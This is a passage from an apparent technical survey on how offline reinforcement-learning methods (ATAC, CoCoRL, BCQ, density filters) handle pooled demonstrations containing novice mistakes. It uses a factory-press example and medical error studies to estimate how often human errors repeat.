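| Walker, medium skill | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
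| Walker, several policies | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |

On the medium-skill hopper log, ATAC did better with wrong rewards than with the right one. But it did much worse with wrong rewards on the logs from several behavior policies, which are the closest thing here to a pooled log. Li and colleagues explain that varied data offers many ways to stay within its support, some good and some bad, so the learner needs a proper reward to choose among them.

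Mixing the policies lowered scores mainly by reducing useful movement, and the record of falls suggests that it did not make the agents unsafe. On the mixed hopper log with negated rewards, PSPI stayed upright for all 1,000 steps of every test run but scored only 31.0, so it was presumably standing more or less still. ATAC stayed upright for an average of more than 900 steps with each of the wrong rewards.

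The agents probably stayed upright because Li and colleagues had removed every transition in which the robot falls from the logs with altered rewards. They explain in an appendix that, with those transitions included, an agent could "stay within support by falling". The survival instinct alone would not prevent a fall that appears in the data. Novice errors in pooled demonstrations pose the same problem, which this experiment avoids by removing the falls in advance.

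The less pessimistic algorithms did worse. CQL averaged about 800 steps on the mixed hopper log with the true reward and about 25 with zero rewards. Part of that drop came from deleting the falls, since CQL lasted only 116 steps with the true reward but without those transitions. The good results also depended partly on the simulator, because Li and colleagues tried up to four settings per algorithm for each log and reward type and kept the one that scored best in test runs.

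They also propose a way to measure how much a log favors good behavior:

estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

J* is the best achievable score, and J_worst is the lowest true score among agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100, the measure is about 11.8 for the medium-skill hopper log and 1.9 for the mixed one, based on the ATAC figures. The measure would be a useful warning sign for a pooled log, but to calculate it for the press, the factory would have to let agents trained on wrong rewards operate the press.

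In a separate, direct test of safety, Li and colleagues used 16 logs from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot receives a reward for doing its job and a cost for unsafe behavior. They removed every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. For comparison, they used the best previous safe-learning algorithm on each task, trained on the full log with the costs included.

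| Method | Logs on which it stayed within the cost limit |
|---|---|
| ATAC on filtered data | 9 of 16 |
| PSPI on filtered data | 6 of 16 |
| Best previous algorithm for each task | 7 of 16 |

This is a respectable result for algorithms that had no information about costs during training, but it only weakly supports the paper's claim that the approach is "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe. Even after filtering, ATAC exceeded the limit on seven logs, and on the two where a car drives in circles it incurred more than five times the permitted cost. Li and colleagues suspect that the circle logs are hard to learn from safely, since other methods also struggled with them, and they call the results preliminary. The test used only three random seeds, and the settings were again chosen by watching the agents in the simulator.

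### Why early endings teach caution

The hopper results depend partly on what Li and colleagues call *length bias*, a tendency for longer episodes in the log to be better ones. An episode ends when the hopper falls, so long episodes come from agents that didn't fall. A learner that tries to keep going while staying within the data ends up imitating those agents.

The third walking robot, a simulated cheetah, always runs for 1,000 steps per episode, so episode length does not depend on how well it runs. On a log that mixed medium and expert runs, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward. With the wrong rewards, it scored between 41.0 and 46.4, below the 64.4 of the policies that made the log.

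In the robot-arm tasks, results depend heavily on how the recordings mark the end of an episode. Li and colleagues changed the recordings so that success ended the episode with a signal that the learner treats as a state it can stay in forever. With that signal, ATAC trained on zero rewards pushed an object to its target in 48 percent of trials, the same rate as with the true reward, while behavior cloning succeeded in 19 percent. They note that the original recordings, in which successes and failures all last 500 steps, generally lack the helpful bias that the signal introduces.

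We can put numbers on the effect for the press. Suppose that after a stuck part the rest of the run is worth 10 points of output, and the reward ignores injuries. Using tongs earns 0.7 now and the 10 points later, for a total of 10.7. Reaching in earns 0.9 now, but one time in five it injures someone and the recording stops. A pessimistic learner assigns the missing part of the run the lowest possible value, here zero. Reaching in is then worth

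0.9 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.9

The learner uses the tongs. Nobody told it that injuries are bad, and it avoids them because they cut runs short.

What follows is an inference from this account, which Li and colleagues did not test. A supervisor who corrects a mistake and lets the run continue removes the signal. If the supervisor prevents a share s of the injuries, and production carries on each time, reaching in is worth

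0.9 + (1 − 0.2 × (1 − s)) × 10 = 8.9 + 2s

Once the supervisor prevents more than 90 percent of injuries, reaching in looks better than using the tongs. At 95 percent, reaching in is worth 10.8, but its value returns to 8.9 when the learned policy runs without a supervisor. Supervision can thus hide the early endings as well as the injuries. Those endings would have lowered the value of reaching in even for a learner whose reward ignored injuries.

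Li and colleagues list intervention among the ordinary sources of helpful bias. They are right about one kind, in which the supervisor stops the press and ends the recording whenever a novice reaches in. Every record of that action then ends at once, and the action's value falls to 0.9 without anyone having to get hurt. But in many workplaces, for good reasons, the trainer instead moves the trainee's hand away, explains the mistake and restarts the line, and the log shows a run of normal length.

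Even an early ending can mislead the learner if it is logged as an ordinary final state. Suppose every step carries a negative reward, for example because the factory counts the minutes it takes to finish an order. An accident that ends the run also ends the penalties, so the learner may prefer it. This is another reason to delete the accident itself from the data, as Li and colleagues did with the falls.

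### Everything between the demonstrations

A learner can also try to infer the safety rules from what people did, instead of relying on a side effect of pessimism. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called CoCoRL. In its driving example, people have different destinations and tastes, so their rewards differ and are unknown, but they all keep their distance and avoid crashes.

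CoCoRL works as follows.

1. Describe behavior by a list of *features*, such as speed or distance from the next car.
2. For each demonstrator i, calculate the average discounted total of each feature over their runs. This gives one point, f(π_i).
3. Draw the *convex hull* of the points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes around them.
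4. Search for the policy with the highest reward among those whose feature totals fall inside the hull.

Every policy in the hull satisfies

f(π) = Σ_i λ_i f(π_i), with λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i λ_i = 1

The proof of safety relies on the method's assumption that each cost is a weighted sum of the features. The cost of a policy in the hull is then a weighted average of the demonstrators' costs, so the policy stays within the limit if every demonstrator does.

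Suppose x measures how much of a run the press spends with its guard open, y measures how much it spends above its rated speed, and the true limit is x + y ≤ 3. The method isn't given this limit. Three experienced operators have feature totals of (1,1), (2,1) and (1,2), so x + y is 2, 3 and 3. Their hull is a triangle, and every point in it is safe.

Suppose we add a novice at (3,2), whose total is 5. The hull now includes that point and everything between it and the others. The point (2.5, 1.5) lies halfway between the operator at (2,1) and the novice, so CoCoRL certifies it, although its total is 4. The area of the certified region grows from 0.5 to 1.5, and all of the added area is over the limit. A learner whose reward rises with speed and easy access would choose the new corner at (3,2).

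Frequency does not affect the hull, so one unsafe demonstrator expands it as far as a hundred would, and adding a thousand safe operators would not shrink it. A count threshold at least excludes a mistake until people have repeated it.

Pooling can hide the problem. If the factory merges the records of an operator at (1,1) and the novice at (3,2), with the operator supplying 80 percent of the runs, the merged average is (1.4, 1.2). Its total of 2.6 is within the limit, so it does little damage as one point among the others. But averaging also removes the variety that CoCoRL needs to learn how far people may safely go. With enough novice runs, the merged point exceeds the limit too.

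The method also cannot identify the novice from the shape of the data, because the same four points could have come from either limit. If the true limit were x + y ≤ 5, all four people would be safe and the larger hull would be correct. Lindner and colleagues prove that their hull is the largest region anyone can guarantee from safe demonstrations alone, so leaving out a suspicious point always excludes area that may have been safe.

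The demonstrations can earn little reward, so a slow but careful trainee causes no trouble, but they must be safe. The paper's conclusion lists this requirement as a main limitation and leaves learning from potentially unsafe demonstrations to future work.

The experiments also rely on safe demonstrations. In random 10-by-10 grids with restricted cells, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, while methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations broke the constraints. In a simulated road junction, CoCoRL was safe whenever it found a policy in the hull, and it earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. When it found none, it fell back on a controller that waited before the junction. Lindner and colleagues generated the driving demonstrations by computer under the shared constraints, so they did not test CoCoRL on a log that includes an unsafe driver.

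A factory can only estimate each person's averages from a sample of runs, which adds sampling error. For two features, one constraint, four demonstrators, a discount factor of 0.95, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, their formula requires about 8,800 runs from each person. More runs would only make the estimate of the novice's point, (3,2), more accurate.

### What people avoid

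CoCoRL uses only what people did, whereas the earlier *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) also uses what they could have done but didn't. Its premise is that a skilled person who takes a longer route probably has a reason. If a more efficient path was physically possible and an expert didn't take it, then that path must break some rule.

The method divides the space into cells and marks every cell on a demonstrated path as safe. It then generates paths the expert could have taken that score better on the task's objective, and requires each to contain at least one unsafe cell. It looks for a map of safe and unsafe cells that meets these requirements. On a 5-by-5 grid, four demonstrations alone left 256 possible maps. Adding the inferred unsafe paths reduced these to three.

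None of the frequency-based safeguards uses avoidance as evidence of danger. A count doesn't distinguish an action that experts avoid because it is dangerous from one that never occurred to them. Chou and colleagues do use this evidence, but they need to know the objective that people were trying to optimize and the physics of the system. CoCoRL doesn't need to know either, but it also doesn't use the evidence from avoidance.

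A single novice run can undo that evidence in a pooled log. Suppose carts carry sheets to the press, and the shortest route passes under a hoist. Experienced drivers always go around. Because every other cell on the shorter route is known to be safe, the method infers that the cell under the hoist is unsafe. If a novice then drives under the hoist and nothing falls, the log contains a demonstration through that cell, and a method that assumes all demonstrations are safe will count the cell as safe.

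The novice's path marks that cell as safe, which contradicts the earlier inference. Chou and colleagues resolve such conflicts by removing the inferred unsafe path and keeping the demonstration. This makes sense if every demonstration is safe, because the inference must then be wrong. But when the log includes a novice, one careless trip cancels the evidence from every experienced driver who went around the cell.

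The paper allows demonstrations to be inefficient, with a cost up to a fixed fraction above that of the best safe path, but they must still obey every constraint. In a test with people steering a simulated car, the method treated paths with less than 90 percent of the human's cost as certainly unsafe, and those with 90 to 100 percent as unsafe with a probability that fell as the cost rose. This protects against mistaking harmless shortcuts for forbidden ones because a driver wandered, but not against a driver who takes a forbidden shortcut, which is the more natural mistake for someone in a hurry.

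### Filters that keep a machine in familiar states

Other methods keep the system where the data is dense instead of inferring a rule. A plain density filter checks one proposed action at a time, which can fail when the system has momentum. For example, a press ram may be at a familiar height and speed when no action can stop it from overshooting into a position that nobody has recorded.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) addresses this problem by combining a density estimate with a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system will settle and stay settled. The combined function accounts for the system's future motion, so a controller can use it to stay in-distribution for a whole run. The function is also learned from data, so the paper analyzes how learning errors affect the result.

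The guarantee concerns only distribution. An engineer who relies on it to protect against injury also has to assume that the dense regions are harmless.

A *barrier function* is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and a filter changes any action that would push it below zero. Engineers normally build the function from knowledge of the hazard, such as the distance between a hand and the die. An engineer who builds it from data density instead is assuming that the demonstrations are safe, because the function then counts a state as safe if it is common in the log. The filter will therefore keep the system close to whatever the demonstrators did most.

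Looking ahead would make little difference when the press jams, because the filter would find dense data at every step. Reaching past the guard is common in the log, and it usually ends with the jam cleared and the line running again, which is about the most common state in the log.

A filter that strictly favors familiar actions might also hinder an emergency stop that would prevent an accident, because people rarely use the stop, so the log contains few examples. Engineers can exempt the stop button by hand, but only if they know about the hazard from a source other than the log.

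## Measurements of human error: how often novices and tired people repeat a mistake

We made up the figure that novices reach into the press by hand on 10 percent of their visits. A mistake passes a count threshold only if it is repeated often enough in the same situation. With a threshold of 10, a mistake that a trainee makes fifteen times in one situation passes, but fifteen different mistakes in fifteen situations do not, because each is counted only once. Researchers have measured how often people make mistakes much better than how often they repeat the same one.

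### Tired interns in intensive care

Some of the best figures come from hospitals that paid observers to follow trainees day and night. *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomized trial with interns, doctors in their first year of training, in two intensive care units in Boston. On the traditional schedule, interns worked 77 to 81 hours a week, with up to 34 hours at a stretch. The new schedule limited them to 60 to 63 hours a week, with about 16 hours at a stretch. Every intern worked both schedules, so the trial measures the effect of long hours on novices but doesn't compare novices with experts.

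A serious error was one that harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule, 36 percent more than the 100.1 on the new one (P < 0.001). The paper gives no interval for that difference. If we treat the 176 and 91 errors behind these rates as independent, the ratio of 1.36 has a 95 percent interval of about 1.05 to 1.75. Errors by the same intern probably aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

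Landrigan and colleagues sort the errors into broad classes. Serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as common on the traditional schedule, and serious medication errors were 21 percent more common. But each class covers much more than a single action in a single state. The examples of medication errors include a tenfold overdose of a drug that raises blood pressure, an antibiotic given to a patient with a listed allergy to it, and an overdose of a sedative, which would add to three separate counts in a log. Landrigan and colleagues don't report whether interns made the same error again with similar patients.

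Interns on the traditional schedule made 11 serious errors in roughly 360 procedures, or 3 percent, which happens to match the pooled rate of reaching into the press. But those errors could have been spread across at least eight kinds of procedure, from drawing arterial blood to lumbar punctures. Nearly all 11 would have to be the same mistake in the same kind of procedure to reach a threshold of 10.

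### A larger trial with the opposite result

A trial published in 2020 tested a similar change in six American pediatric intensive care units, with trainees in their second year or later. Each unit spent eight months with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months with shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order. Observers recorded 1,268 serious errors by trainees on the long shifts and 1,723 on the short ones, or 79.0 and 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days. After adjustment, the error rate on the short shifts was 1.53 times the rate on the long ones (95 percent interval 1.37 to 1.72).

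The trainees slept almost four hours more per week on the short shifts, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Workload is a better explanation, because each trainee had an average of 8.8 patients on the short shifts and 6.7 on the other schedule. The Boston trial had added a fourth intern to keep the workload level. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Charles Czeisler, an investigator on both trials, says one unit already had ten patients per trainee before the change, and that adding a quarter more brings it to "a breaking point".

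The results are inconclusive. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per trainee, the short shifts had about half the error rate of the long ones (ratio 0.54, interval 0.35 to 0.85). When they grouped workloads into thirds instead, the short shifts again looked worse, with a ratio of 1.32. The ratio also varied between units, from 0.24 to 5.90.

Shift length alone therefore can't predict the number of errors in a pooled log, and two hospitals with the same rota could have very different counts. The 2020 trial doesn't show whether particular errors recurred in similar situations either. It also makes supervision harder to study than the Boston trial did, because its "near miss" category combines intercepted errors with errors that reached the patient but caused no apparent harm.

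### Errors per prescription

A patient-day contains many decisions, so it is a poor unit for our purpose. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* (Ryan, Ross and colleagues, 2014) uses a unit closer to a single decision, the prescribed item, which is one medicine for one patient. Pharmacists in Scottish hospitals checked 44,726 items and found errors in 7.5 percent of them. The table leaves out two small groups of prescribers.

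| Prescriber | Share of all items | Share of all errors | Errors per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctors | 52.1% | 51.3% | 7.4 |
| Second-year doctors | 11.9% | 13.7% | 8.6 |
| More senior trainees | 16.1% | 18.9% | 8.8 |
| Consultants | 3.2% | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Unknown | 14.5% | 12.2% | 6.3 |

First-year doctors erred only about 1.2 percentage points more often than consultants, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 2.5 if we treat the items as independent. Ryan and colleagues also cite a study of 20 English hospitals that found a clearer gap, with error rates of 8.4 percent for first-year doctors, 10.3 percent for second-year doctors and 5.9 percent for consultants. Consultants may write harder prescriptions, which would hide part of their advantage. In Scotland, the type of hospital mattered more than the doctor's grade. Teaching hospitals had 1.82 times the error rate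 of district hospitals after adjustment (1.68 to 1.97).

Doctors in their first two years still made 65 percent of the errors in this record, because they wrote 64 percent of the items. In our press example, the trainee accounted for a fifth of the log, but a hospital's log may consist mainly of novices' decisions. The prescriber's grade was unknown for one item in seven, so a hospital might not be able to separate the beginners' records.

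The most common error, at 28.6 percent of the total, was leaving out a medicine the patient needed. If the engineer defines only prescriptions as actions, the log won't record the omission. If "no drug" is also an action, it will be among the most common in almost every state, since most patients rightly don't receive most drugs. A frequency-based safeguard would then permit the omission.

Many of the other errors were incomplete, unsigned or illegible prescriptions, which a learned policy could hardly copy. The 173 overdoses, 0.39 percent of all items, are a better match for the dangerous shortcut on the press. Ryan and colleagues list errors by type but don't break the overdoses down by patient and drug, so it's unclear how many were the same mistake.

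A single mistake can cause many errors without repeating any one of them often. Someone attached another person's list of prescriptions to one patient's chart, which produced 16 "wrong patient" errors. That total is above a threshold of 10, but the prescriptions were presumably for different medicines, so the count for any one medicine would not have risen by more than one or two.

### Slips and false beliefs

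The reason for an error may be a better guide to whether a person will repeat it. Ryan and colleagues also surveyed 548 junior doctors, 508 of whom described an error of their own. About 44 percent of these errors were *slips*, where the doctor had the right plan but carried it out wrongly, and 22 percent were *mistakes* in the narrow sense, where the plan itself was wrong. The rest were other types or too vague to classify.

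A doctor who ticks the wrong line by accident will probably make a different mistake the next time they slip, but a doctor who believes a wrong dose is right will prescribe it to every such patient until someone objects. Colleagues with the same training may share the belief. If this is correct, false beliefs are the main danger for a count threshold, even though slips are twice as common. This is only an inference, because the survey didn't follow anyone to see what they did next. Slips can also repeat, for example if a prescribing screen always shows two similar drugs side by side.

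By the same reasoning, tired people should repeat the same error less often than novices do, but the Boston trial gives some reason to doubt this. Long shifts increased diagnostic errors more than other kinds, and a tired doctor could repeat a diagnostic error by skipping the same check on every patient.

### What a caught error leaves behind

In the Boston trial, other staff intercepted 141 of the interns' 267 serious errors before they reached the patient. Another 84 reached the patient without detectable harm, and 42 caused an injury.

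An intercepted error may or may not appear in the log, depending on what the hospital records. The intern who ordered the tenfold overdose wrote 0.2 units a minute, and a nurse had the rate changed to 0.02. A log of drugs given contains only the correct rate, so the count for the overdose doesn't rise. A log of orders may contain the intern's rate followed by the patient's response to the corrected one. In that case the count for the overdose rises by one, and its outcome looks as good as that of the correct dose.

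An error that someone corrects afterwards is different because the action has already taken place. The patient with the allergy received one dose of the antibiotic before anyone noticed, and had no reaction. Even a careful log of drugs given would record this as a real action with a harmless result. Two thirds of the 126 serious errors that reached patients caused no detectable harm, so a learner that judges actions by recorded injuries would treat most of them as harmless.

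A correction can also come too late to fix the record. One intern miscalculated a patient's fluid balance as a surplus of 20 milliliters when it was 2,000, and reported the patient as stable. A nurse was worried, a senior doctor recalculated, and the patient got a drug to remove the fluid. If the log keeps the intern's figure, the earlier decision not to treat looks reasonable because the patient appears to have been in balance.

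Sixty-five percent of the errors the Scottish doctors described had not reached the patient. This is slightly above the Boston share, but people choose which errors to report and may prefer the ones that ended well.

### When new doctors arrive

If colleagues catch this much, patients should fare about as well as usual when new trainees start work. Researchers have studied this for decades as the "July effect", named after the month when American trainees begin. An early review, *July effect* (2011), covered 39 studies and found little evidence to separate the effects of inexperience from those of poor supervision or the loss of people who knew how the hospital worked. Psychiatric News (2011) nevertheless reported the review's conclusion as proof that the effect is "no myth".

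Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues reviewed 113 studies in *Reassessing the July Effect* and found no effect on deaths or major complications. The odds of each were 1.01 times as high early in the training year as later on (interval 0.98 to 1.05 for death and 0.99 to 1.04 for major complications). Four studies reported more near misses, medication errors or other undesirable events early in the year. If supervisors catch errors, one would expect more errors without worse outcomes, and Zogg and colleagues list closer supervision among several explanations. They also suggest that new trainees may be more cautious or have less direct contact with patients, or that there may be no effect.

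*A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect*, a more recent paper, compared deaths from bleeding in the upper digestive tract and found an odds ratio of 1.10, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.40. This result fits the same pattern but is less precise.

These comparisons probably understate novices' errors, because a trainee in June has only eleven months more experience than one in July, and many patients see senior doctors in both months. Death rates also don't show which action went wrong, whether anyone repeated it, or who stepped in. But the rates are consistent with the problem on the press, where good supervision made novices' mistakes look harmless.

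### Fatigue outside medicine

Other work confirms that tired people do worse, but it shows even less about which actions they take. *Doctors’ Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* cites a 2011 review of health care and other industries in which the risk of an accident at about 12 hours of work was twice that at 8 hours. Accident rates measure outcomes, so they don't distinguish a driver who left the road after braking late from one who steered too sharply.

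*Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 sleep-deprivation studies, covering 959 trainee doctors and 1,028 people who were not doctors. After less than 30 hours awake, the doctors' performance fell by 1.5 standard deviations, and the other group's fell further. Lower scores and slower reactions make errors more likely, but they don't show that tired people choose the same wrong action. The laboratory tests also had no supervisors, who might catch an error in real work.

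Surveys have a related weakness, since the odds of reporting an error don't show how many times a person made it. In *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, 661 trainee doctors answered questions about their work and their errors. Those who slept less than six hours on working days had 1.66 times the odds of reporting errors (1.10 to 2.51), and those with more than six on-call shifts a month had 1.87 times the odds (1.16 to 3.02).

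### A log of 100,000 prescriptions

At the Scottish rate, a log of 100,000 prescriptions would contain about 387 overdoses. Whether any of them pass a threshold of 10 depends on how many situations the engineer distinguishes. For simplicity, suppose the overdoses are spread evenly and at random over the situations, and that "dose too high" counts as a single action.

| Prescriptions | Situations | Expected overdoses in each | Chance that a given situation has at least 10 |
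|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 39 | almost 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3.9 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.4 | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 39 | almost 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.007 |

With 100 situations, there is about an even chance that the overdose reaches the threshold in at least one. With only ten, it passes in all of them, even though nobody has a particular habit of overdosing. Scattered errors are more likely to reach the threshold when situations are defined more coarsely or the log is longer.

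Real errors won't spread evenly across situations, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Ten identical overdoses in one situation, under 3 percent of the 387, would be enough. The threshold is harder to reach if colleagues intercept overdoses and the log records only drugs given. If they stop half, the chance in the second row falls from 0.007 to about 1 in 30,000.

BCQ's cutoff of 0.3 would be much harder to pass, because with four actions it rejects any action that makes up less than about 9 percent of the choices in a state. An overdose would have to be 23 times as common in some state as it is on average to reach that level. The 7.5 percent rate of prescribing errors in the Scottish data would be too low even if every error had been the same one, spread evenly across states.

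The intensive care trials report errors per patient-day, so even this rough arithmetic requires converting their rates, which we can try to do only for some errors. Interns in Boston wrote about eight medication orders per patient-day, so they made roughly one serious medication error per 100 orders. We can't convert diagnostic errors to a rate per test, because some had nothing to do with a test. One intern, for example, failed to examine a patient's back and missed the rash that points to Lyme disease. So although interns on the traditional schedule made 18.6 diagnostic errors and interpreted 280 tests per 1,000 patient-days, we can't conclude that they made almost 7 errors per 100 tests.

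The engineer also determines how many decisions a patient-day contains. The interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, which is 0.6 per 100 decisions if the log has one decision per hour and 2.3 per 100 if it has one every four hours.

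## Controlled experiments: adding weaker demonstrators to the data

Hospital records show how often novices make mistakes, but not how an algorithm would behave after training on their decisions. Researchers can test this by training the same algorithm on skilled people's recordings, first alone and then with less skilled people's recordings mixed in. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment with simulated robot arms. Its algorithms are now several years old, but it is still useful because its data came from six people whose skill the researchers had graded, while most experiments of this kind use data from programs.

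### Six operators with smartphones

The operators steered the arm with their phones while watching a video stream, some from thousands of miles away. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of each single-arm task. In the Can task, the arm picks up a drink can and puts it in a bin. In Square, it picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod, which takes more precision. The arm receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and no other reward.

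On Can, the best pair averaged 143 time steps per demonstration, and the weakest pair averaged 304. If we pool equal numbers of demonstrations from the two pairs, the weakest pair supplies 68 percent of the recorded steps. On Square, it supplies 66 percent. The trainee's records of jams outnumbered the veterans' for a similar reason. The weakest pair's share is probably even higher in the states that follow a mistake, such as a missed grasp, but Mandlekar and colleagues don't report that breakdown.

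Mandlekar and colleagues trained each algorithm on each dataset with three different random seeds. They tested the policy 40 times during training, in 50 simulated runs each time, and reported the best success rate. This overstates every method's performance, because the best of 40 noisy scores is partly luck. When they used the last policy, or the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out data, the success rate fell by 10 to 100 percent relative to the best policy's.

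### How BCQ and recurrent cloning use the recordings

The version of BCQ for Atari games drops actions whose probability is too low relative to that of the most common action. BCQ works differently for a robot arm because the arm's possible movements are continuous.

1. Train a generative model on the log, so that it proposes movements like those people made in the current state.
2. Draw a set of candidates from the model, 10 during training and 100 when the arm is running.
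3. Estimate the value of each candidate and choose the highest.

During training, the best of the 10 candidates replaces the maximum over all possible actions in the formula for Q. The original algorithm also adjusts each candidate slightly before scoring it. Mandlekar and colleagues found that this step made results on human data much worse, so they left it out for that data.

This is a frequency-based safeguard even though it has no explicit threshold. If the model reproduces the frequencies in the log exactly, a habit with a pooled probability of 3 percent, like reaching into the press by hand, will be among 100 candidates 95 percent of the time and among 10 candidates 26 percent of the time. With 100 candidates, the running policy can therefore nearly always choose the novice's habit, and whether it does depends on the estimated value.

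Like plain behavior cloning, recurrent cloning predicts what a person would do next without using rewards or values, but it has a memory of the last few steps and trains on ten-step sequences. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people may act on more than what they see at that moment, so the memory should help. It may also let the policy distinguish a hesitant run from a brisk one and continue in the same style, which a policy that treats every state separately can't do.

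They also tested conservative Q-learning and IRIS, a hybrid designed for recordings from several people. IRIS uses a value estimate like BCQ's to choose a nearby target state every few steps, and a recurrent network then moves the arm toward that state.

### What the weakest pair did to the results

These are the success rates in percent:

| Task and training data | Plain cloning | Recurrent cloning | BCQ | Conservative Q-learning | IRIS |
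|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, best pair (100 demonstrations) | 83.3 | 99.3 | 62.0 | 20.7 | 96.0 |
| Can, best and adequate pairs (200) | 90.7 | 100.0 | 68.7 | 30.7 | 98.0 |
| Can, best and weakest pairs (200) | 76.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 20.7 | 91.3 |
| Square, best pair (100) | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 | 0.7 | 60.0 |
| Square, best and adequate pairs (200) | 56.7 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 56.7 |
| Square, best and weakest pairs (200) | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 | 1.3 | 56.7 |

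Adding the weakest pair's 100 demonstrations lowered BCQ's success rate from 62.0 to 48.0 percent on Can and from 32.0 to 15.3 percent on Square. On the same data, recurrent cloning's success rate rose from 99.3 to 100 percent on Can and from 66.0 to 73.3 percent on Square.

With three seeds, BCQ's drop on Can could still be chance (p is roughly 0.06 in a t-test), but its drop on Square is less likely to be (p is roughly 0.01). Recurrent cloning's gains are within the noise, so the safer conclusion is only that the weak demonstrations did it no visible harm. The seeds also repeat only the training, and nobody recorded a second pair of beginners, who might have made different mistakes.

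Plain cloning, which has no safeguard and no value estimates, also lost 7 points on Can and 12 on Square. So at least some of BCQ's drop probably comes from mixing different ways of moving the arm, rather than from its safeguard letting the beginners' mistakes through. That mixture would confuse any learner that looks only at the current state.

BCQ was also weak on human data before anyone added beginners. Trained on 200 demonstrations of Square by a single skilled operator, it succeeded 50.0 percent of the time, against 84.0 percent for recurrent cloning. Trained on skilled operators' data for a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them, BCQ succeeded 7.3 percent of the time and recurrent cloning 71.3 percent. Yet BCQ did better than recurrent cloning on Can when both learned from computer agents' logs, with 75.3 percent against 68.7 percent. Most of those agents never completed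 the task, so BCQ can learn from data with many failures, at least when computer agents produced it.

The experiment also didn't test adding another 100 demonstrations from the best pair, so we can't separate the effect of weaker operators from the effect of more operators. The closest substitute is adding the adequate pair's demonstrations, which raised BCQ's success rate by 7 points on Can but lowered it by 10 on Square, so even demonstrations from people who aren't beginners can make BCQ worse.

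### Failure and danger

Mandlekar and colleagues measured success and left safety to future work. An arm that drops the can scores zero whether the can lands on the table or on someone's foot, so their results don't show whether any policy became more dangerous.

The weaker operators' recordings also make mistakes look mild, because the operator's recovery hides much of the mistake, as the supervisor's did on the press. Those operators mostly took longer to finish, so a missed grasp only delays the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Mandlekar and colleagues used for conservative Q-learning, a fumble that adds 20 steps lowers the value of the actions before it by 18 percent.

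Those recoveries may be useful. A robot has to learn how to try again after a missed grasp, and someone who misses more grasps records more second attempts. This could explain why recurrent cloning worked so well with the weakest pair's data, but Mandlekar and colleagues didn't test it by removing the recoveries. If it is correct, deleting all the beginners' runs would remove useful data along with the mistakes.

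### One hundred thrown cans

A second dataset, Can-Paired, more closely resembles a log with a repeated mistake. One experienced operator recorded two runs from each of 100 starting positions. In the first run, the arm put the can in the bin, and in the second it picked up the can and threw it out of reach. The two runs are similar until the arm grips the can.

Suppose an engineer treats "can in the gripper" as one state with two possible actions, placing the can and throwing it. After Mandlekar and colleagues set aside a tenth of the runs for validation, each action has about 90 records. Throwing would therefore pass nearly all the count thresholds that researchers use in practice, and the ratio of its count to that of the most common action would be about 1. But every throw earns a reward of 0 and every placement earns 1, so the reward identifies the mistake perfectly. If frequent errors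 help a learner recognize bad actions, they should help here.

| Algorithm | Success on Can-Paired, percent |
|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 6.0 |
| BCQ | 44.7 |
| Plain cloning | 64.0 |
| Recurrent cloning | 70.0 |
| IRIS | 75.3 |

Recurrent cloning is almost perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations by a skilled operator, but adding the throws lowers its score by nearly 30 points. This drop is expected because the method is trained without the reward, so it has no basis for choosing which run to copy. BCQ and conservative Q-learning were trained with the reward but still did worse than the methods that only imitate.

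This result counts against the argument that a correct reward lets a learner benefit from frequent mistakes. Two popular algorithms failed to use 100 clear examples, though the argument may still be right in principle. But we don't know how many of their failures were throws, because the success rate doesn't distinguish a thrown can from a missed grasp. BCQ succeeded on only 62 percent of runs when it learned from the best pair alone, so many of its failures here were probably ordinary fumbles.

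### Mixing in random behavior

Mandlekar and colleagues compared a few fixed mixtures. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, instead increased the share of bad data in steps, using expert runs of simulated robots and runs by agents that moved at random. One of the algorithms they tested, TD3+BC, chooses high-value actions but subtracts a penalty for the squared distance from the recorded action. Their own modified version is TD3BC++. These are the scores for a two-legged walking robot, where an expert scores about 100:

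| Share of random runs | TD3+BC | Conservative Q-learning | TD3BC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104.5 | 104.0 | 102.9 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 100.8 | 104.1 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 97.8 | 104.3 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 93.2 | 104.4 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 77.0 | 100.2 |

TD3+BC collapsed when the random share reached 30 percent, but on the one-legged hopper it scored about 112 at every share. Engineers therefore have no general tipping point to use as a limit on bad data.

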